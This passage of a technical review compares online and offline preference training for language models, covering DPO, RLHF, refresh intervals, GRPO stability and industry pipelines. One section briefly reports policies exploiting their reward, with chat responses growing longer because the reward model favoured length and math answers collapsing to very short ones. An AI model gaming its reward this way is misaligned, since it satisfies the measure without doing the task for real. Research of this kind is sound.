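When the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that model can represent. DPO instead fits the recorded preferences as closely as it can, which may not give the highest reward. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO, which collects new responses, does no better than offline DPO. When neither model can represent its target but both can express the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

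That last result does not readily explain the DeepMind gap, because online DPO in this theory gets labels for its new responses from the true preferences, to which Tang and colleagues' proxy had no access. The second row is more relevant to their experiment, because a policy has more to learn than a reward model of the same size. It also fits their finding that the gap narrowed as policies grew, although other things changed besides size.

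Shi and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2 Large, using another model as the source of true rewards. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was limited, but online DPO won when only the reward model was limited. Online DPO also won when both were limited, probably because the reward model was too weak.

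When data is limited, training a reward model can work better than DPO even if both models are large enough. Shi and colleagues study a two-token task in which quality depends on only k of d features. They prove that the reward model's error can fall roughly as k log(d)/n with n comparisons, while DPO's falls only as d/n. DPO has to learn how the first token affects the second, which makes its task depend on many features even when the reward depends on few. With 1,000 features, of which 50 matter, the reward model would need about a third as much data as DPO, ignoring constants.

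But the faster rate requires a method that searches for the best small set of features, which is usually impractical for large d. A practical alternative has an error of about √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², and for datasets that large, the practical method's guarantee is weaker than d/n. The proof therefore shows that a large advantage is possible in principle, but not that ordinary reward-model training achieves it. However, in the experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, ordinary reward models learned preferences better than DPO when data was scarce.

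Shi and colleagues also offer another explanation for what appears to be Swamy and colleagues' ROUGE-L result. They cite it as a case where online DPO couldn't help because the policy was too limited, rather than because judging was as hard as writing.

### Theories in which offline training can do as well

Some recent work gives reasons to expect strong results from offline training too. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) examines how quickly training identifies the best response, ignoring the exact probabilities of the others. Kang measures this by the reward lost when always choosing the response that the learned reward ranks highest.

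Kang proves that this loss falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons, n, whereas earlier results for the whole policy gave a rate of 1/n. Reducing the expected loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 would take 100 times as many comparisons at the 1/n rate, but about twice as many at the exponential rate. For online training, the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds the training runs. The earlier bound for the whole policy grew with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

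The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all others by at least a fixed amount. When the learned reward's errors are small enough relative to that amount, the top choice is correct and the loss is exactly zero. The assumption is doubtful for language, since changing a word or a comma often produces an almost equally good answer. Like Kim and colleagues, Kang gives the online learner true labels for its new responses.

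Kang's results help explain why both kinds of training can work well, but not why one outperforms the other. They suggest that a difference could arise because a reward model may already identify the best response while the policy's probabilities are still far from optimal. Tang and colleagues measured the quality of the responses the policies wrote, which depends on those probabilities.

*Humanline* explains the gap through prospect theory, a behavioural economics account of how people misjudge probabilities. On this view, on-policy sampling approximates people's impression of what a model is likely to produce. The paper also argues that clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit how far an update can change a response's probability, reproduces a bias in human perception. If so, developers could get the same benefit by training selectively on data from any source. The paper reports that offline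 versions of its method matched online training while running up to six times faster. That would challenge the view that on-policy sampling is essential, unless the selection mostly keeps responses that the current policy might have written anyway.

### Predictions that would separate the explanations

More labelled data could help show whether the gap comes from a simple judge or a limited policy. Swamy and colleagues predict that the gap will vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would determine the best policy as well as the reward. If the model can't represent the best policy, the theory of Shi and colleagues allows the gap to persist. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller parts of their dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10–12 points. They conclude that closing the gap in summarisation would need far more pairs than were available. A golden model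 like the one in the DeepMind experiments could label millions of new pairs and extend the test to larger datasets.

The two-word task could help separate Swamy and colleagues' simple-judge explanation from the coverage explanation. Researchers could remove a large share of the sensible answers from the offline pairs and repeat the comparison. Judging an answer would still be about as easy as writing one, so the simple-judge explanation predicts little or no gap. Under the coverage explanation, the gap could return, because the offline loss would no longer control the probability of the missing answers.

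Adding HyPO to Tang and colleagues' experiment, with the same pairs and golden judge, could show how much of the online advantage comes from controlling the KL divergence. If KL control is the main cause, HyPO should match the online policy's peak. If it falls well short, ranking the new responses must matter too.

Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap between online and offline training in multi-turn conversations and in agents that plan many steps ahead, where writing a good response is much harder than judging one. But longer responses are also harder for any dataset to cover. Both explanations therefore predict a wider gap on longer tasks, which makes those tasks less useful for telling the two explanations apart.

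Tajwar and colleagues' explanation depends more on the starting policy. If a stronger SFT model already wrote the best responses fairly often, online training should add little, even on a long task with few labelled pairs. Tang and colleagues deliberately started from a mediocre policy, so their experiments do not test this prediction.

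## Later experiments on how fresh the responses need to be

The theories differ on why a policy learns more from its own responses, and they offer little guidance on how often developers should collect new ones. Collecting them at every step is slow because each update has to wait for the slowest response in the batch. In semi-online training, a copy of the policy writes the responses, and developers update the copy to the policy's latest weights only after a set number of steps. Between updates, the copy can write responses for many batches in parallel. Tang and colleagues' results with partial shuffling suggested that slightly outdated responses are good enough, and later experiments measured how outdated they can be.

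### Refreshing the model that writes the responses

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model copy that writes the responses. They refreshed this copy at every step in the fully online runs and never in the offline runs, where the starting model wrote every response. For comparison, they also used GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.

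The experiments covered mathematics and general chat. In mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known one, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect response. The researchers skipped a prompt if its responses were all correct or all wrong. For chat, they used 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. A reward model scored the responses, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

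The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4-1106 as judge. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
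| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| DPO, every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

(The original chat table has two column headings in the wrong order. The figures here follow a later table in the same paper, which repeats some of the results under the right headings.)

Offline DPO achieved slightly more than half of the gain from fully online training on Math500 and slightly less than half on AlpacaEval. Refreshing every 100 steps closed the gap in mathematics, and refreshing every 10 steps nearly closed it on AlpacaEval. The differences among the refreshed runs are too small to rank them, especially as the published margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

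Guo and colleagues' comparison combined the initial shift between the dataset and the starting model with the policy's drift during training. Lanchantin and colleagues generated their offline responses with the starting model, which removes the initial shift, and used the same judge to rank responses in every run. The main remaining difference between their online and offline runs is the drift during training.

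In the mathematics runs, however, the researchers also updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the copy, whereas it stayed fixed in the offline run. They kept it fixed in all the chat runs, so chat gives the cleaner comparison, and the gap was larger there.

Refreshing the responses also added new information, because the answer checker or reward model judged responses that the offline run never included. Tang and colleagues' proxy had learned only from the offline pairs, so its judgements added no new information. The Meta results therefore show that new responses with new judgements help, but they don't explain why new responses helped in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

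Repetition may account for some of the gap in chat. At 32 prompts per step, a full run of 1,500 steps goes through the 1,000 prompts 48 times. If the offline run reused stored pairs, it could have overfitted to them. Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on separate prompts would have limited the effect of any overfitting.

The tolerable delay differed between tasks. In chat, refreshing every 100 steps made training too unstable to use. The chat runs used a KL penalty a tenth as strong as the one in the mathematics runs, and an optimiser setting that dampened small updates less. Both probably let the policy change more between refreshes, so the number of steps alone doesn't reliably indicate how outdated the responses are.

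Refreshing the responses did not prevent the policy from exploiting the reward. In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. In mathematics, online runs with a fixed reference model could collapse into very short answers. Short answers were more often correct at the start, so the policy kept shortening its answers until its score on separate problems fell. Updating the reference model made this collapse less likely.

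### When outdated responses make training collapse

Reinforcement learning systems have the same reason to let the copy of the model that writes responses fall behind. *Part II* (2025), a report on the ROLL Flash training system, tested GRPO and several related methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, allowing responses to lag by two or eight policy versions. All the methods performed about as well as training with no lag. The delayed runs scored slightly higher on two mathematics benchmarks and slightly lower on a third.

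Much longer delays cause problems for GRPO partly because of how it corrects for them. It weights each outdated response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a few responses can get weights so large that they dominate the update. They track this with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one response in a group of eight has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 17²/107, or about 2.7.

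The method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and subtracts a baseline chosen to make the updates less noisy. It kept training stable with responses up to 128 steps old. DPO doesn't use these weights, so semi-online DPO doesn't have this source of noise.

A developer can't tell from rising scores alone whether a refresh interval is safe. Song and colleagues also measured how long unstable GRPO runs lasted. The number of updates before collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate and, in their Llama experiments, barely depended on the refresh interval. Halving the learning rate can therefore make an unstable run last twice as long without making it stable. They recommend testing a chosen combination of refresh interval and learning rate over the full length of the intended run.

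### One more round of labels

Human labellers can't keep up with a refresh every 10 steps, but they could rank a second batch halfway through training. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this schedule in *BPO* with Gemma-2B, using a reward model in place of the labellers. Every method used the same total number of labelled pairs. As in the Meta experiment, the starting model generated the offline responses.

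The paper's method, BPO, also changes the reference model. It measures the policy's change from whichever version of the policy wrote the current responses, whereas ordinary online DPO always measures it from the SFT model. The table shows win rates against human-written responses.

| Training | Summarisation | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.8% | 66.2% | 51.2% |
| Offline DPO | 72.0% | 82.2% | 77.5% |
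| BPO, two rounds | 80.2% | 89.1% | – |
| Online DPO, every step | 77.2% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| BPO, every step | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.7% |

One extra round raised the win rate by 8 points on summarisation and 7 on helpfulness. Changing the reference model must have contributed to this gain as well as fresher responses, because on summarisation two rounds of BPO beat ordinary DPO, even though DPO used new responses at every step. Using a fixed reference model that was much better than the SFT model did not reproduce the gain.

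Updating the reference model lets the policy move further from where it began. In the IPO version with β = 0.1, each pair has a target margin of 5. The margin starts again from zero after an update, so a repeated pair could have a target as high as 10 relative to the SFT model. Moving further can improve a policy that has not reached its peak, but it can also lead to over-optimisation. This experiment could not detect over-optimisation against the reward model, because the same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results.

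Updating the reference model at every step made BPO's training deteriorate quickly. The researchers prevented this by training five sets of add-on weights together and merging them. But in the Meta mathematics runs, updating the reference model made training more stable. The two experiments used different models and training settings, so neither result gives a general rule.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, collected new responses in complete rounds. They trained Llama 2 7B to put safety before helpfulness and measured the share of its responses that were safe. Offline DPO on an existing dataset reached 71.8%, even after they fine-tuned the starting model on the dataset's safe responses. One round of DPO on the model's own responses, ranked by a reward model, reached 86.7%. A second round, using responses from the improved policy, reached 99.7%.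 The second gain suggests that using the starting model's own responses solved only part of the problem, although the researchers also updated the reference model between rounds.

The extra rounds didn't improve helpfulness. Measured by a separate model, offline DPO scored −1.62 and the policies from repeated rounds scored about −3. PPO from the same starting model scored 4.47 and gave safe responses 99.6% of the time. In ordinary conversations, repeated DPO scored 0.678 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 0.611 for offline DPO, but GPT-4 preferred each of them to the dataset's chosen responses equally often, at 55%. PPO again scored highest, at 0.718, so new responses didn't make DPO as good as PPO on these tasks.

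### Whose responses to use first

Whether the starting model's own responses are a good place to begin depends largely on the model. Several studies report that off-policy pairs match or beat on-policy ones, but they often use "on-policy" for a single batch from the starting model, which Lanchantin and colleagues call offline. Those studies test where the first batch should come from, and don't show that refreshing the responses later is unnecessary.

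Sun and colleagues tested both questions by training several models for two rounds. In each round, the pairs came either from the UltraFeedback dataset or from the model as it was at the start of that round. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of pairs, in order | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
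| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Dataset, then own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Own, then dataset | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% |

Llama did best with its own responses in both rounds, while Zephyr did best with the dataset first and its own responses second. The two smaller models did best with the dataset in both rounds, though Phi-2 hardly changed under any of the four sequences. A weak model can therefore, like Zephyr, benefit from fresh responses later even if it should not start with them.

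The loss can also affect whether this order works. When the researchers replaced DPO with SLiC, moving from the dataset to Llama's own responses reduced its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. They note that DPO did not cause a similar drop.

Stronger models can supply a useful first batch too. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral 7B model with only supervised fine-tuning learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been through further training, learned more from their own pairs. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' results for Zephyr, which is also based on Mistral 7B.

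Using responses from a weaker model is less promising. *CroCo* (2026) reports that training the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on pairs from aya-3B improved it by at most 1.7 points, and often had almost no effect or made it slightly worse. EuroLLM's own pairs had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But aya-3B is much smaller, so poorer responses may also have contributed.

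A developer can combine both sources. The equal mixture that Li and Khashabi tested also worked best on their second dataset, HelpSteer2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a win rate of 25.1% there with its own pairs, 24.8% with the dataset's pairs and 29.1% with the mixture. The mixture also beat HyPO, which adds a KL penalty to DPO, by about 2 points.

The researchers also checked whether response length explained why the model's own pairs worked better in mathematics and coding. The advantage did not grow with length, which is some evidence against the idea that a model's own responses help mainly because a dataset can't cover long answers. However, the comparison used responses generated before training, so it provides little evidence about drift.

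### A research agent trained offline

Online training is especially expensive for research agents, because writing one response can involve many web searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) spent about $350 on search fees to train an 8-billion-parameter agent for 50 GRPO steps. Each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

The researchers avoided these costs by training another agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded research sessions from stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each task several times, and an evaluator model scored the attempts. The researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which produced up to four preference pairs per task and about 21,000 in total. Although they never refreshed the responses during DPO, the pairs came from the model they were about to train.

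The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker before DPO | OffSeeker after DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
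| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. OffSeeker also slightly outperformed WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained online, on BrowseComp-ZH (26.6 against 25.5). These results show that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but they don't rule out a benefit from online training, since the agents learned from different tasks and sessions. OffSeeker already had most of its ability after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added only 1 to 4 points.

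After online reinforcement learning, the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2's score on BrowseComp-ZH rose from 28.3 to 44.1, while DeepDive-9B's fell from 15.7 to 15.1. The larger agent's gain is a reason to doubt that offline training is generally enough, but the agents differed in too many other ways to attribute the gain to size. OffSeeker's DPO gains were similar in its 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

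Zhou and colleagues list the search cost of training OffSeeker as zero, but this excludes collecting the data. A sample of their tasks needed 11.2 tool calls on average. At that rate, 33,000 sessions would involve about 370,000 calls. If every call were a search, they would cost about $370 at the paper's price. That is close to the cost of the 50 GRPO steps, before counting the model's own attempts. The saving comes mainly from reuse, because other developers can train on the published sessions without paying for the searches again.

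### When refreshing adds little

Once a model can write some good responses, how much refreshing them helps depends more on the task and the judge. New responses help with the qualities the judge measures but can make others worse. In the Meta experiment, online DPO with the chat reward model greatly raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics and chat together, with a suitable judge for each, reached 57.3% on Math500 and gave slightly better chat scores than training on chat alone.

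Repeated rounds of DPO can fail even with an accurate judge. Xu, Fu and colleagues used test cases to check programs, which left little room for error. Repeated DPO failed to improve Code Llama at 7, 13 or 34 billion parameters on the APPS programming problems. The largest model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems before preference training, 34.2% after repeated DPO and 44.4% after PPO.

On the harder CodeContests problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% before preference training. It solved none after offline DPO, 3.2% after repeated DPO, and 22.4% after PPO. The researchers conclude that DPO is poorly suited to such difficult tasks.

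The way they built the APPS pairs may be part of the reason. For many problems, the model wrote no correct program, so they took the winner from the dataset and paired it with one of the model's failures. *AIR* had found that always pairing a winner from another source with the model's own loser made the model worse than it was before training. In *3D-Properties* (2024), using the dataset's solutions as winners and the model's own responses as losers gave mathematics scores 3 to 4 points lower than taking both from the model.

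Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems where the model's responses were all correct or all incorrect, and their online DPO matched GRPO in mathematics. But their model could already solve almost half of the Math500 problems. On a task where the model almost never succeeds, skipping such problems would leave few pairs to learn from, however often the developer refreshed the responses.

The Meta experiment used a single 8-billion-parameter model. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that larger policies tolerated older responses, which suggests that bigger models might need fresh responses less often. But the largest policy they compared had only 2.8 billion parameters, so a developer of a much larger model would still have to test how often to refresh the responses.

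## Static preference datasets in industry after 2024

In 2023, developers of open models usually did preference training by running DPO on a downloaded file of ranked responses. The best-known example is Zephyr-7B, which a team at Hugging Face released that October. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on conversations that another model had written, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback pairs that GPT-4 had scored. Tang and colleagues cited Zephyr among the successes that led them to ask whether online training was necessary.

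The large laboratories had started with online feedback. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) had people rank responses from the policy while it was training, though they found this awkward and recommended collecting labels in batches. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI trained a reward model mostly on responses from SFT models, then used online reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported in 2022 that it updated its preference models and policies roughly every week with new human labels. Meta also collected labels weekly for Llama 2 in 2023, on responses from the latest versions of the model. Google's report on Gemma 3 (2025) describes distillation from a larger model followed by reinforcement learning, with rewards from human preference data, code tests and known mathematical answers.

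The later move away from fixed datasets was therefore mainly a change among open-model and academic groups, and it was only partial.

### Who writes and ranks the responses

The table shows how the preference stage varies across four reports: Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and *Ministral 3* (2026) from the French company Mistral.

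| Report | Who writes the responses | Who ranks them | When new responses arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Recent versions of Llama 3 | Human annotators | In each of six rounds |
| *Tulu 3* | Mostly other models, sometimes the SFT model | GPT-4o | Never |
| *Olmo 3* | Other models, mainly two sizes of Qwen3 | Nobody for some pairs, a GPT model for others | Never |
| *Ministral 3* | The current policy | A pairwise reward model | At every step |

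Meta kept the offline DPO loss but had annotators rank new responses in each round, and DPO used only the latest batches. The DPO stages also had fewer updates than the SFT stages, which limits how far the policy can drift from its pairs within a round. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better. That result is weak evidence against online training, because Meta's DPO pairs were also fairly recent.

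Llama 3 fits Tang and colleagues' conclusion that offline methods are not bound to do worse. They argue that an offline algorithm with repeatedly updated data is effectively an online one, and that developers can therefore avoid much of the performance loss by generating the data more carefully.

Ai2 built the Tülu 3 dataset once. Four models drawn from a pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the winner, and a randomly chosen answer with a lower average became the loser. The SFT model wrote one of the candidate answers for 19,444 (about 7%) of the 271,409 pairs used to train the 8-billion-parameter model. In Ai2's tests, including such pairs gave better results than using only other models' answers, which is consistent with Tang and colleagues'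 finding that pairs close to the starting model are beneficial.

Ai2 also had some evidence from an early test that online training wasn't worth the extra effort. It trained the same SFT model on UltraFeedback with several methods, and PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO used directly. Tang and colleagues found a clear advantage for online training in this situation.

| Method | Settings tried | Average benchmark score |
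|---|---|---|
| SFT model | – | 55.7 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5–55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| DPO, adjusted for response length | 6 | 46.8–57.3 |

PPO did no better than the SFT model, and the best offline run beat PPO by nearly 2 points. However, Ai2 tried three times as many settings for the winning method as for PPO, and PPO differs from DPO in its loss as well as in the source of its responses. Based on this test, a developer with limited time could reasonably prefer DPO, but the test didn't measure how much DPO would have gained from fresh responses.

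Mistral compared online DPO with an offline version for Ministral 3. The online method used a reward model that gives the probability that each response is the better one. The loss uses these probabilities, as Calandriello and colleagues' did, instead of treating every win alike. Mistral reports that online DPO significantly improved alignment with human preferences over both the SFT models and the offline version, but it gives no figures for the offline version, so the size of the gain over it is unknown.

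Mistral gives an example of a fault that online training corrects. Its models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly, and the developers automatically counted any looping response as the loser. A dataset of other models' responses would rarely contain this fault.

### Why Ai2 kept fixed pairs

A year after Tülu 3, Ai2 still used a fixed DPO dataset for Olmo 3. One reason it gave, for the reasoning version, was that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. Qwen3 32B was one of the few strong open models whose reasoning developers could copy.

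Ai2 therefore used the same kind of text in preference pairs. It paired each Qwen3 32B response with one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. Geng and colleagues had proposed this method, which needs no judge. Tülu 3's method would have been harder to apply because it depends on a varied pool of models, and few open reasoning models were available.

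For the version that answers without extended reasoning, Ai2 also tried to update its older method, in which a GPT model ranks responses from a pool. The table shows average benchmark scores for a 7-billion-parameter development model.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Ai2's previous dataset | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a newer judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
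| The same, with the worst response always the loser | 57.4 |
| Pairs from a large and a small Qwen3 model | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pairs | 60.4 |

Using better models and a better judge did not raise scores by itself. Ai2 suspects that all the responses had become so good that the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed, and scores rose once it deliberately made the rejected responses worse. In the earlier Tülu 3 experiments, however, replacing the responses in older datasets with ones from newer models had helped. The results may have differed because the later pool contained too few weak models.

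The final dataset for this version had 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026).

However, training no longer ended with fixed preference pairs. Ai2 followed DPO with online reinforcement learning, and the two stages improved different things. The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each stage.

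| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain on AIME. The fixed pairs produced all of the gain in chat, and reinforcement learning then reversed about a third of it. Ai2 also found, for the reasoning version, that reinforcement learning improved the model more when starting from the DPO model than from the SFT model. So Ai2 now uses the static dataset partly to prepare a model for online training. It didn't report an online DPO stage for comparison, so these results can't show how much performance was lost by using fixed pairs.

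### What developers use instead

Some developers replaced fixed preference pairs, while others kept them and added online stages afterward. Their methods fall into four groups, and the DeepMind findings are much more relevant to some groups than to others.

Llama 3's training rounds and Ministral 3's online DPO both refresh the preference pairs. They are the closest to what DeepMind tested, since they keep a direct loss and change which model generates the responses and when. The later experiments on refresh intervals also apply to these methods.

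NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a stage of reinforcement learning against a reward model, using human feedback, after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on many tasks at once. A reward model trained on preference pairs raises the same puzzle as Tang and colleagues' proxy. Tang and colleagues left PPO out of their experiments because it has no obvious offline version, but they expected some of their findings to carry over to it.

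In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a program verifies mathematical answers, tests code, or confirms that a response obeys stated constraints. Each result is new information, which explains why online training helps.

Checkable answers also leave less room for over-optimisation. Ai2 removed the KL penalty from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation or instability. However, about a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning version were general chat, which a language model had to score, and chat performance fell. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.6 on AlpacaEval after DPO, 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 69.1 after 2,300 steps, the same score as before DPO.

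Mistral's reasoning models were also weaker in conversation than at solving problems, so it ran online DPO after reinforcement learning, removing the reasoning from each response before the reward model scored it. The 14- and 8-billion-parameter models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model did not, although Mistral's own human evaluators preferred it. Responses sampled from the current policy seem especially useful at this point in training, since the policy already differs greatly from the SFT model.

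In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a teacher model scores them token by token, whereas in ordinary distillation the student trains on responses the teacher wrote. This method is newer to preference training and differs most from the DeepMind experiments.

### A teacher that scores the student's own words

The usual score for a token is

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

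where both models see the prompt and everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student gave a word a probability of 0.2. If the teacher would have given it 0.6, the score is +1.1, and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.01, the score is −3.0, and training makes it less likely. Where the two models agree, the score is zero.

The average of this score over the student's own responses equals −KL(student, teacher), so raising it brings the student closer to the teacher. Tajwar and colleagues associate this direction of KL divergence with reinforcement learning. The feedback is also much denser than preference labels, because a 500-token response gets 500 scores, while a pair of whole responses gets one label.

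*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) describes on-policy distillation as a core technique in post-training. It also proposes keeping the teacher close to the student by making the teacher from the same base model with a learned prompt instead of new weights. Smaller differences between the two mean smaller updates, which should reduce the student's risk of forgetting other skills.

Within months of scaling up reinforcement learning, NVIDIA added distillation from several specialised teachers to its successive reinforcement learning stages for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one such distillation stage for the Super model, in which 35% of the prompts went to teachers for agent tasks, 25% to those for reasoning, 20% to those for alignment and 15% to those for the use of visual tools. For the other 5%, the teacher was the student's own checkpoint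 from the end of reinforcement learning, which helps keep the student from drifting too far from that checkpoint.

Each response needed only one pass through its teacher, and the method required no answer checker or text written by the teacher. Scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few training steps and then declined. NVIDIA did not use the method for the smaller Lightning model.

This pipeline still uses preference data indirectly. NVIDIA trained the alignment teacher with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using newly collected preferences, and the student then learned from that teacher.

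In on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own responses, and a more capable model provides new information about them. This most resembles Guo and colleagues' original experiment. The success of on-policy distillation is therefore weak evidence for Tang and colleagues' narrower result, which involved no such information.

### Whether the DeepMind papers caused the change

The DeepMind papers had some direct influence. Mistral credits its online DPO method to Guo and colleagues, as does Hugging Face in its training library. *Ministral 3* does not cite Tang and colleagues or Calandriello and colleagues, but its contributors include a Yunhao Tang, the same name as the lead author of the 2024 comparison. If this is the same person, citations would understate the influence.

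The timing makes it unlikely that the DeepMind papers played a larger role. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were already refreshing the responses in their preference data before the papers appeared, so Llama 3's repeated rounds of preference training continued an existing practice. NVIDIA describes Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, a year and a half after Tang and colleagues' paper, as its first effort to scale up reinforcement learning in post-training.

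The rise of reasoning models better explains that later change. *Olmo 3* attributes the importance of reinforcement learning in recent pipelines partly to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an open model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and to the rapid adoption of closed reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models showed large gains on problems with checkable answers. Developers who wanted the same gains had to have their models generate new responses during training, regardless of their views on preference pairs.

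Easier sampling probably helped too. Once a developer has a system that can generate and score long responses for reinforcement learning, using it for online DPO takes little extra engineering. Mistral used both methods on its reasoning models. NVIDIA released its reinforcement learning software and task collection openly, which leaves other developers with less to build. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because the software improved at the same time as reasoning models succeeded.

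Most plausibly, the DeepMind papers gave open-model developers a practical method and a careful demonstration of a problem that large laboratories were already working around. The main push towards online training came from elsewhere.

The distinction between online and offline training has nevertheless become a common way to think about training. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) first divide the field by whether the responses come from the model being trained or from another source. They argue that responses from other sources can introduce behaviour the model would rarely produce, and that its own responses expose the mistakes it makes. On this view, it makes sense for Ai2 to train first on pairs from other models and then online.

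### What keeps fixed pairs in use

Static datasets most obviously save computing, because the model does not have to generate text during training. Ai2's final DPO run for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 took 10 hours on 8 Nvidia H100 processors, or 80 processor-hours. The run for the 70-billion-parameter model took 19 hours on 64 H100s, or about 1,200 processor-hours.

Reusing responses may save even more, because developers rarely train a model only once. For Olmo 3, Ai2 tried different learning rates and dataset sizes and compared nine hand-designed mixtures of prompts. Stored responses can be reused in any number of these trials, whereas each online trial must generate and rank new ones. Ai2 found its reinforcement learning experiments so long and expensive that it could not test the full range of datasets and algorithms. The problem is worse for reasoning models because their responses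 are so long. Even with fixed pairs, Ai2 chose the prompts for its reasoning model by experimenting with shorter responses that contained no reasoning.

Online training also needs a judge that stays reliable as the policy changes. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000, or roughly 4 cents per prompt. A single online run does not necessarily need more ratings than that, but other runs can't easily reuse them.

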